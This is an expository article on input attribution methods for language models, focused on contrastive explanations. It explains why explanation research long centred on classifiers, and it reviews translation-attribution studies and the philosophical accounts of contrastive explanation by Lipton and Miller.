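# Contrastive attribution for generated text, and why language-model explanation began with classification

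## How input attribution works, for a classifier and for a text generator

Input attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Researchers at first used these methods mostly on classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, and later applied them to language models, which write text. Contrastive attribution, a variant suited to language models, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model predicting one word rather than a specified alternative.

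In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Most people would say that "dog", and perhaps "stop", led to "barking". Whether GPT-2 relied on the same words depends on how it uses the six words to predict the next one.

### From words to a probability

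A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually one token each, but a model may split longer ones into several. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for attributing generated text, gives the example of "Explanation", which may become "Expl" and "anation". For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.

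Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the route. Layer by layer, the model adds information from earlier tokens to the list of numbers at each position. At the last position, here the one for "from", it multiplies the final list by a matrix and obtains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

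$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_t(y_t)}}{\sum_{w \in V} e^{z_t(w)}}$$

Here $z_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ at step $t$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

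The model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the generated prefix, the tokens the model has already generated. Once GPT-2 has generated "barking", that word becomes part of the input for the next step.

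### Four ways to score a token

Let $q(y_t \mid X)$ be the number we want to explain, such as the logit or probability of "barking". $X$ is the sequence of embeddings the model reads at that step, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

The gradient norm measures how strongly $q$ would react to a tiny change in a token's embedding:

$$S_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid X) \rVert_1$$

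The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, and the norm sums the absolute values of these entries. The result is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token made "barking" more or less likely.

Gradient × input keeps the sign. It estimates how much the token, as it stands in the input, added to $q$ or took away from it:

$$S_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid X) \cdot x_i$$

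The idea comes from linear models, in which a feature contributes exactly its weight times its value. A deep network has no such fixed weights, and the gradient is the closest substitute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the method as a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function with the straight line (or flat plane) that touches it at the actual input.

Erasure measures how far $q$ falls when the token is gone:

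$$S_{E}(x_i) = q(y_t \mid X) - q(y_t \mid X_{\neg i})$$

$X_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, instead stop every layer from attending to the token, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. Erasure involves no approximation, but it takes an extra run of the model for every token. It also feeds the model broken text, so some of the fall in $q$ may come from the oddity of "Can you the dog from" rather than from losing what "stop" contributed.

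Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to repair a fault in the plain gradient. They show the fault with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $f$ would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline input $X'$, for text usually a row of zero embeddings, move in a straight line to the real input, and collect the gradients on the way:

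$$S_{IG}(x_i) = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, q\big(y_t \mid X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The score is the token's share of the change in $q$ between the baseline and the actual input. In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full change. With many tokens, the scores add up to $q(X) - q(X')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

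Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these answers is somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

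Completeness also fails for some current models. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks changes abruptly as the input moves along the path, and gradients don't capture abrupt changes. Even with 200 steps, the scores missed the true change by a median of 47 per cent. Freezing the selection reduced this error to 17 per cent. The ranking of tokens was still useful. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the output fell faster than under random deletion for 91 per cent of the generated tokens.

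The choice of $q$ also matters. Nguyen explained the same generated tokens using their logits, log-probabilities and probabilities, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. A logit concerns one token alone, while a log-probability also falls when the logits of competing tokens rise. Switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every gradient at a given point by the same number, which would not change a ranking based on gradients at that point alone. But Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients from many points, and the ranking can change because the multiplier differs between points.

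### One output, or a new one at every step

A classifier that labels a film review positive or negative runs once and gives one output. Attribution yields one score per input token, and a reader can take a high score on "dull" as evidence for "negative". A generator needs a new row of scores for each token it writes, as Sarti and colleagues explain, and each row is longer than the one before. If "barking" follows six tokens, it gets a row of six scores, the next token gets a row of seven, and the rows for a full answer form a matrix.

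Formally, text generation differs little from classification. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generation step as a classification with the vocabulary as the classes, so any method made for classifiers can produce that step's row of attribution scores. However, Pramanik and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, think that most existing methods suit models that encode a finished text, and that the linear approximations in those methods miss part of how a generator builds on its own output.

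The generated prefix causes a more practical problem, because the model's own outputs have become inputs. Suppose a model is translating "The dog is black" into French and has written "Le chien est". For the next word, "noir", Integrated Gradients puts most of the weight on those three French words, since they help to predict what comes next. If the analyst holds them fixed and scores only the prompt, the weight moves to "black". Each result is correct, but for a different question. In Nguyen's measurements on 120 factual questions, the generated prefix received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting markers. A reader who took these figures as a measure of the prompt's influence would badly underestimate it.

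### Faithful, plausible, useful

If a method gives "dog" the highest score for "barking", the explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people regard as the reason. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's computation used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness and that this is dangerous. Its worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

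They therefore argue that human opinion cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would need no explanation. They argue that users' success cannot test it either, and give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

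The usual substitute is to delete the tokens with the highest scores and see whether the model's output changes. This favours erasure, which uses nearly the same operation to compute its scores, and it has the same problem with broken text. Ye and colleagues built a test with a known answer. All but one of the examples in each prompt fit two rules. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" could be doubling or adding two letters. The remaining example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", rules out doubling. A model that answers correctly must have used that example, so a faithful method should rank it near the top. Erasure generally did best. Ye and colleagues call this unsurprising, because removing that example makes the task unsolvable. The simple gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients, though Ye and colleagues ran every method except Integrated Gradients in a contrastive form. No method worked reliably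 across all the tasks and the six models. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected something like this, and recommend that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a given model and task.

Simulatability measures how useful an explanation is by how well a person who has it can predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on people, using text and tables of data. Only two clearly improved people's predictions, one only for tables and the other only in one type of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

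Such studies are expensive, and some researchers now use a language model in place of the person. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the stand-in can do well without the explanation. They balanced their samples so that the model under study was wrong half the time, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the class names, stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the model's mistakes. Hiding the class names created a new problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which class each hidden label stood for.

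### Citations and training data

Two other practices are also called attribution. In the first, a chatbot prints a link beside a sentence so that the reader can check the claim. The linked document may support the sentence without having influenced it, and the model may have drawn on a document it does not cite. In the second, researchers measure whether a passage in the prompt raised the probability of an answer, which is input attribution applied to passages instead of tokens.

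Training data attribution looks for the examples that shaped the model during training. For "barking", it would search the eight million web pages GPT-2 learned from, perhaps for stories about noisy dogs. Input attribution takes the trained model as given and divides the credit for its prediction among the six words of the prompt.

### The word before "barking"

Applied to those six words, gradient × input gives its highest score to "from". Yin and Neubig report that the token just before the prediction often scores highest. They also tested sentences in which a determiner fixes the form of a noun. In "lifting this mouse", the determiner "this" rules out "mice" and stands directly before the noun, while in "criticize this upset child" an adjective comes between them. They scored each method by the average of one divided by the rank it gave to the determiner, so a perfect score is 1. On GPT-2,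 gradient × input scored 0.984 for sentences of the first type and 0.345 for the second, where random scores reached 0.401. The method had apparently been picking out the word next to the noun, which was the determiner only in the first type. On GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model, it scored 0.419 and 0.358, close to chance both times, so the method does not give the last word a high score on every model.

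The high score for "from" makes sense, because a verb after "from" has to end in "-ing", which rules out "bark", "barked" and most of the vocabulary. But GPT-2 picks one token from tens of thousands, a choice that depends on both grammar and meaning, and a single row of scores combines the evidence for both. "Crying" and "walking" follow "from" just as well as "barking" does, so the high score on "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

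## Up to 2021: why explanation research concentrated on classification, and the translation studies that did not

Yin and Neubig took the methods they applied to "barking" from earlier research, most of which dealt with models that choose one label from a short list. Up to 2021, researchers trying to explain an NLP model usually asked why it had classified a review as negative or a claim as false. A smaller group asked why a translation system had produced a particular word.

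### Explaining a label

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, became a common baseline for later methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it for a function $f$ that returns the probability of one class. LIME makes many copies of a text, each with some words missing at random, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then looks for a simple model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain:

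$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the text $x$ with some words removed, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ rules out explanations with more than a chosen number of words. In the version for text, $g$ is linear, and its coefficients, one per word, are the explanation.

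Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the test messages. But in LIME's explanation of one prediction, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

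This explanation is easy to read because the classifier had only two classes, so a word that counted towards "Atheism" counted against "Christianity" by the same amount. With more than two classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. That would be manageable for a few dozen newsgroups, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the explanation into the model. One component selects fragments of the text, called a rationale, and another makes the prediction from those fragments alone. Training favours rationales that are short and coherent but still sufficient for the prediction, and it uses no labels for which fragments to pick. Lei and colleagues applied the method to two tasks that don't require the model to generate text. They tested it on sentiment analysis with several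 aspects to rate, where people had marked the relevant passages, and its rationales matched these passages much better than those of an attention-based method. They also illustrated it on question retrieval, which means finding earlier questions similar to a new one.

### The dispute over attention

An attention layer combines a model's representations of the input words into a weighted average. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights, which are positive and sum to 1, can be read as each word's share in the decision. Across a variety of NLP tasks, the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based scores for the same words, and very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

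Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and had treated each weight as if they could change it independently. In a trained model, the weights can't vary independently, because the same parameters must produce them for every text. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, which left the case against attention as an explanation unproven.

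Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, ran a deletion test in which they repeatedly set the largest attention weight to zero, as described in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020). If the weights explained the prediction, removing the largest ones should have changed it.

Attention weights can mislead because they apply to representations that already mix information from several words, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*. A high weight on "dog" may therefore reflect information from "stop".

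Whether attention explains a model's output may also depend on whether the model classifies or generates text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why some researchers found attention interpretable and others did not. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) reports that they ran experiments on text classification, inference between sentences and translation, and that the results depended on the type of task. Evidence from classifiers alone therefore can't show whether attention explains a translation.

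### A benchmark made of labels

DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark so that researchers could test explanation methods on the same data with the same measures. It brings together seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. In all seven, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Possible answers | Average length in tokens |
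|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | How a medical treatment affected an outcome, according to a trial report | increase, decrease, no significant effect | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | yes, no | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | The reviewer's opinion | positive, negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether sources bear out a claim | supported, refuted | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question is right | true, false | 303 |
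| CoS-E | The answer to a common-sense question | one of several listed answers | 28 |
| e-SNLI | How one sentence relates to another | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 16 |

DeYoung and colleagues simplified some of these tasks. They left out the FEVER claims that were labeled as lacking enough evidence. MultiRC has questions with several correct answers, and they turned each proposed answer into a separate item to mark as true or false.

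ERASER measures plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. For faithfulness, it uses deletion. Let $j$ be the class the model predicted for a text $x$, and let $m(x)_j$ be the probability it gave that class. If $r$ is the rationale, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, and this falls to 0.40 once the words "the acting was terrible" are gone. The rationale then has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Another measure, sufficiency, tests whether the rationale contains enough information for the prediction on its own. DeYoung and colleagues state that the formula assumes a classification setting, and they regard the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

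Even work on text generators used data of this kind. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a model that handles every task by turning one text into another, to justify its answers, for example by writing "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". T5 can also produce free text, but all four datasets in the experiments had labels as answers, and two were the versions prepared for ERASER.

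### What the surveys counted

Surveys suggest that explanation research focused on classification, but they don't compare the number of papers on classification and generation. Danilevsky and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They searched the titles of papers from the main NLP conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "explainability" and "interpretability", found 107 papers, and kept the 50 that dealt with how a model arrives at its result. The most common topic was question answering, with nine papers, but a question-answering system may pick an answer from a list or write one, so the topic alone doesn't show whether those papers studied classification or generation.

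Their 50 papers include some on generation, such as work on simplifying sentences and on writing programs to solve mathematical problems. The search probably missed others, because a translation paper that displayed attention weights only in passing was unlikely to have "explainability" in its title.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) offer more direct evidence in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. They take nearly all their examples from film-review classification, and say they chose a task with a text as input and a class as output because most interpretability methods apply to such tasks. They had compared methods across the field, and their judgement concerns what the methods can do as well as how researchers have used them.

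Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, cover a much wider range of research on neural networks for language. Explaining predictions was, in their words, a "relatively under-explored area" in 2018, whatever the output, and generation was a small part of it. Their few examples of explanations built from parts of the input include the rationales of Lei and colleagues for sentiment and a study of models that turn one sequence into another.

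### What researchers did learn about language models

Researchers studied language models and translation systems extensively in these years, but mostly with other methods. Belinkov and Glass trace this tradition to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 trained small networks to predict the next item in artificial sentences and found that they had learned word categories.

The most common method was probing, in which researchers run a trained model on sentences, record its internal activations, and train a separate classifier to predict a linguistic property from them. In one study that Belinkov and Glass describe, Shi and colleagues (2016) probed systems that translated English into French and German. The classifiers recovered a good deal of grammatical information, with local details in the lower layer and more abstract information in the upper one.

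A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017) could predict tense from a translation system's internal representations about 90 per cent of the time, yet the system's translations had the correct tense only 79 per cent of the time. Input attribution is supposed to show how information in the input affects the word the model writes, which probing does not.

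Researchers also tested language models and translation systems on minimal pairs, which differ in one word or feature. In Sennrich's 2017 test, a translation system assigns a probability to a correct translation and to a copy with one deliberate error, such as a verb that no longer agrees with its subject. He generated nearly 100,000 such pairs automatically. Linzen and colleagues (2016) used more than a million examples to examine subject-verb agreement in language models. The models handled many common cases but needed direct training on the grammatical task to solve harder ones.

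These tests already compared a target with a foil, although not under those names. They showed which of two outputs a model scored higher, and therefore whether it followed a grammatical rule, but not which input words had produced that result. A model might choose "are" because the subject was plural, or because another plural noun stood just before the verb.

### Why a label is easier to explain

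In the paper on their software library, Sarti and colleagues attribute the focus on classification partly to the extra work of explaining generated text. Explaining a classifier's output for a 100-token prompt takes 100 scores, one per token. If a generator writes a 100-token answer to the same prompt, each new token needs a score for every token before it. That takes 100 scores for the first token and 199 for the last, for a total of 14,950.

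The amount of computation these scores require depends on the method. Gradient × input needs a separate backward pass through the network for each generated token, so a 100-token answer takes about 100 times as many passes as a label. Erasure scales better in a model like GPT-2 that processes text from left to right, because one run with a token blanked out gives new probabilities at every later position, and 199 such runs cover the whole answer. Someone still has to make sense of the 14,950 scores, and Madsen and colleagues cite social science work according to which a good explanation selects one or two causes from many.

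Classification also gave researchers human annotations to check their explanations against. ERASER's annotators largely agreed on which passages supported an answer. On the six datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues report agreement, average Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A similar exercise for "barking" would be harder to set up, because one annotator might mark "dog" and another "from", both with good reason.

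The deletion test is also simpler with labels. "Negative" remains a possible output after any deletion, so researchers can compare its probability before and after. After the same deletion, a generator may produce nearly the same answer in different words, and the probability of the original wording would then fall sharply.

Sarti and colleagues also blame a shortage of tools. Of the packages they list, Thermostat, transformers-interpret, ferret and the code for ERASER could not handle generated sequences. LIT, a tool from 2020, could, but users had to write their own code to connect it to the most popular library of language models. Ecco only began to support the type of model used for translation while Sarti and colleagues were developing their own package. But most of these packages date from 2020 or later, when the focus on classification was already established. Their developers probably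 supported what most researchers were doing, which made it easier for later researchers to do the same.

Yin and Neubig suggest another cause. They wonder why so few studies had tried to explain language models, and "posit" that the large number of possible outputs may be responsible, since it makes ordinary attribution scores uninformative. They offer no test of this as a historical claim, but the mathematics gives it some support. Suppose we explain the log-probability of a token $y$. From the softmax formula, its gradient is

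$$\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_{w \in V} p(w)\,\big(\nabla z(y) - \nabla z(w)\big)$$

where $z(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ and $V$ is the set of possible outputs. Each term compares $y$ with one alternative, weighted by how probable that alternative is. For a classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative", only one term is not zero, and explaining "positive" amounts to explaining why the model preferred it to "negative". For "barking", the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The comparison with "crying" may depend on "dog" and the comparison with "walking" on "stop", but the gradient returns only their weighted average.

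A plainer explanation is that researchers studied the models people were using. In 2021, Madsen and colleagues named models like BERT as the prime example of large NLP models in research and industry. BERT is trained to fill in missing words, but people mostly adapted it to tasks with labels. Yin and Neubig mention only a few earlier attempts to explain language models, one of which applied existing methods to BERT's predictions of missing words.

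### Translation and other sequences

Translation systems also have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and they also write one token after another. Yet researchers were examining the contribution of individual source words from the start of neural translation. In 2015 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. To choose output word $t$, their system forms a weighted average of its representations $h_i$ of the source words:

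$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, h_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ti} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_{ti}$ form a table with a row for each word of the translation and a column for each source word. Belinkov and Glass reproduce one for a sentence translated from English into French. Most of the large weights lie along the diagonal, because the two languages often put words in the same order. The diagonal reverses at "European Economic Area", because French puts the noun first.

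This took no extra computation or special tools, since the system had to calculate the weights anyway. A reader who knew both languages could also check them, because it is usually clear which English word corresponds to a given French one. The table is a plausible explanation, but Bahdanau and colleagues judged it by inspection, and the later objections to attention apply here too. The weights also cover only the source sentence, not the influence of the French words already written.

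Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Explaining the Predictions of Black-Box Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, presented a method that needs no access to a system's internals. Like LIME, it runs the system on many altered inputs. It translates sentences similar to the original and estimates which input words make which output words appear. It then groups strongly connected words, so the explanation is a few clusters instead of a full table of scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to uncover biases in translation systems. They could do this despite long outputs and a large vocabulary because they only had to explain the words in the original translation.

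In the same year, Ding, Liu and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. LRP passes a score backwards through the network from the output. Suppose a unit has a score of 6, and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value. In the simplest version of the method, the inputs receive 4 and 2, and the process repeats in the layer below. Unlike attention weights, LRP scores cover both the source sentence and the words already translated. Ding and colleagues used them to examine translation errors, such as missing or repeated words. Their evidence is mostly individual cases, so it shows how LRP can help with debugging more than it shows how faithful the scores are.

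LRP conserves the total score from layer to layer, and Voita, Sennrich and Titov made use of this in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They adapted the method to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. At every step they divided the total between the source sentence and the generated prefix:

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

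Systems trained on more data relied more on the source, and concentrated their reliance on fewer words. During training, the balance between source and prefix shifted in several distinct stages rather than steadily. Voita and colleagues also replaced the prefix with unrelated text to see whether a system would continue it and ignore the source. Systems that had seen only correct prefixes in training were more likely to rely too heavily on the prefix than systems trained to reduce this problem. These findings required no human rationales, because Voita and colleagues compared systems with one another rather than explanations with people's opinions.

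Other studies of translation from 2019 onwards, which Sarti and colleagues list, used attribution to examine word alignment and how systems decide what a pronoun refers to. Together, these studies suggest that a large vocabulary alone did not deter researchers. In translation, unlike open-ended writing, the source sentence leaves few serious candidates for the next word. If the English sentence describes the dog as "black", there is little choice but "noir" after "Le chien est", and an analyst can usefully ask where "noir" came from without naming an alternative. In open-ended writing, many words could follow "Can you stop the dog from". If Yin and Neubig's conjecture is right, the difficulty probably lies more in how many alternatives remain plausible than in the size of the vocabulary.

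Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) extended rationales to language models in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They look for the smallest set $S$ of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word:

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w}\, p(w \mid y_S) = y_t$$

Here $y_S$ is the text reduced to the words in $S$, and $y_t$ is the word to explain. Six words have only 64 subsets, but 100 words have more than $10^{30}$, so Vafa and colleagues search greedily. They start with no words, add the one that most increases the probability of $y_t$, and repeat until $y_t$ is the model's first choice.

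Language models are not normally trained on text with most of its words missing, so Vafa and colleagues first train the model further on texts with random gaps. The rationales therefore explain the adjusted model rather than the original. In their tests, greedy rationales were smaller and more faithful than those from the methods they were compared with, including gradients and attention. They were also the closest to the words people had marked in a new set of annotated examples. So annotators can supply a reference for judging explanations of next-word predictions, at least for well-chosen passages.

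The search stops only when the chosen word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary. A rationale for "barking" must therefore contain enough evidence to rule out both "bark" and "crying", but it does not show which words in the rationale ruled out which alternative.

### After 2021

The imbalance persisted after the rise of chatbots. In 2024, *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, by Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, still described existing methods for text as mostly tailored to classification, with only recent attempts to explain generation. The paper lists 17 difficulties, several of which don't arise in classification. For instance, researchers have to decide which words are worth explaining, since a word like "the" may depend on little that came before it. And when a generator draws its words at random, the same prompt can produce different words,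 each needing its own explanation.

Since then, researchers have designed and tested more methods specifically for generated text, among them those of Nguyen and of Pramanik and colleagues in 2026. It is hard to say how far this has corrected the imbalance. In *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 257 papers published up to December 2025 and named interpretability as one of nine challenges common to all kinds of text generation. This confirms that the problem is still open, but the review covers text generation in general and does not compare the number of explanation studies for generation with the number for classifiers.

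Amara and colleagues also knew of no comprehensive benchmark for explanations of generated text, comparable to what ERASER provided for classification. They propose building one from pairs of sentences that differ in a word known to matter. For example, replacing "loving" with "strict" in "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" should change the next word, and a good explanation of that word should give a high score to whichever of the two adjectives is in the sentence.

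## 1990 to 2021: contrastive questions in philosophy and in text classification

"Why did GPT-2 predict 'barking' instead of 'crying'?" is a contrastive question, and philosophers had studied such questions decades before GPT-2. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), Bas van Fraassen considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It may mean why Adam ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. Speakers seldom state it because the context usually makes it obvious.

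### Lipton's difference condition

Peter Lipton gave the idea a causal form in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He held that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and some don't help to explain why P happened rather than Q. To pick out the ones that do, Lipton's Difference Condition requires the explanation to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's failure to happen. Lipton calls P the fact and Q the foil. Yin and Neubig call the fact the target.

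Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him, and if Oxford had not, the invitation explains why he went to Monash instead. Lewis also wanted to go somewhere he had good friends. That was one cause of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends in both places. Similarly, the word "from" supports both "barking" and "crying", so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts one rather than the other.

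Lewis had proposed instead that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that this rule accepts some causes that don't explain why P happened rather than Q. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, yet it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. It would fail Lipton's condition, because the Oxford invitation is a corresponding event.

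Lipton admits that his condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even though there is only one thermometer. A language model's prediction also involves only one case. GPT-2 computes the logits of "barking" and "crying" from the same six words, so no word is present for one and absent for the other. But a word can raise one logit more than the other, which turns Lipton's yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree.

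### Miller's review

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers. The review, published in a journal in 2019, draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first main finding is that people who ask "Why P?" want to know why P happened instead of some Q, even if they don't mention Q. Miller believed most researchers in explainable AI were unaware of this.

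Miller draws his evidence partly from philosophical arguments like Lipton's and partly from experiments. The psychologists Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people explain an event by citing whatever was abnormal about it. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people prefer to cite its faulty seals, because other shuttles also launched through oxygen and did not explode. Miller lists several later experiments that support this account. He also cites user studies by Lim and Dey, who found that people often asked software "Why not ...?"

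These studies are good evidence that people select causes by comparing an event with some other case. They are weaker evidence that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree with that claim, holding that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them but also ask why-questions without a foil, usually out of curiosity about how something came about. The experiments were about everyday events, so they don't show that a contrastive explanation of a neural network would help anyone. Yin and Neubig later tested this by asking people to predict GPT-2's output.

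The practical argument for contrastive explanation depends less on psychology. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Saying that the animal has six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", whereas a full explanation would have to cover the other features too. Miller reports Lipton's point that an answer to "Why P rather than not-P?" must include all the causes of P. He also complains that most AI systems built for contrastive questions did not look for the difference between the two cases, and writes that giving the user two complete explanations loses the advantage of asking a contrastive question.

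### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations, which explain why the model predicted the target rather than the foil for a given input, from counterfactual explanations, which show how to change the input to make the model more likely to predict the foil. If the target is "barking" and the foil is "crying", a contrastive explanation might give "dog" a high score. A counterfactual explanation might replace "dog" with "baby", if that led GPT-2 to predict "crying".

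Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) discusses the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for people affected by automated decisions, and calls them contrastive because they identify changes that would have produced a different outcome. But Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) point out in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* that a contrastive explanation need not be counterfactual, since it can also consist of highlighted words or a written reason.

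A counterfactual explanation can add words that are not in the original text, which highlighting cannot do. But it shows only one change that is enough to alter the output, and quite different changes might work equally well. A contrastive score can show that a word favoured the target even when deleting that word would not change the prediction.

### Separating the dentist from the surgeon

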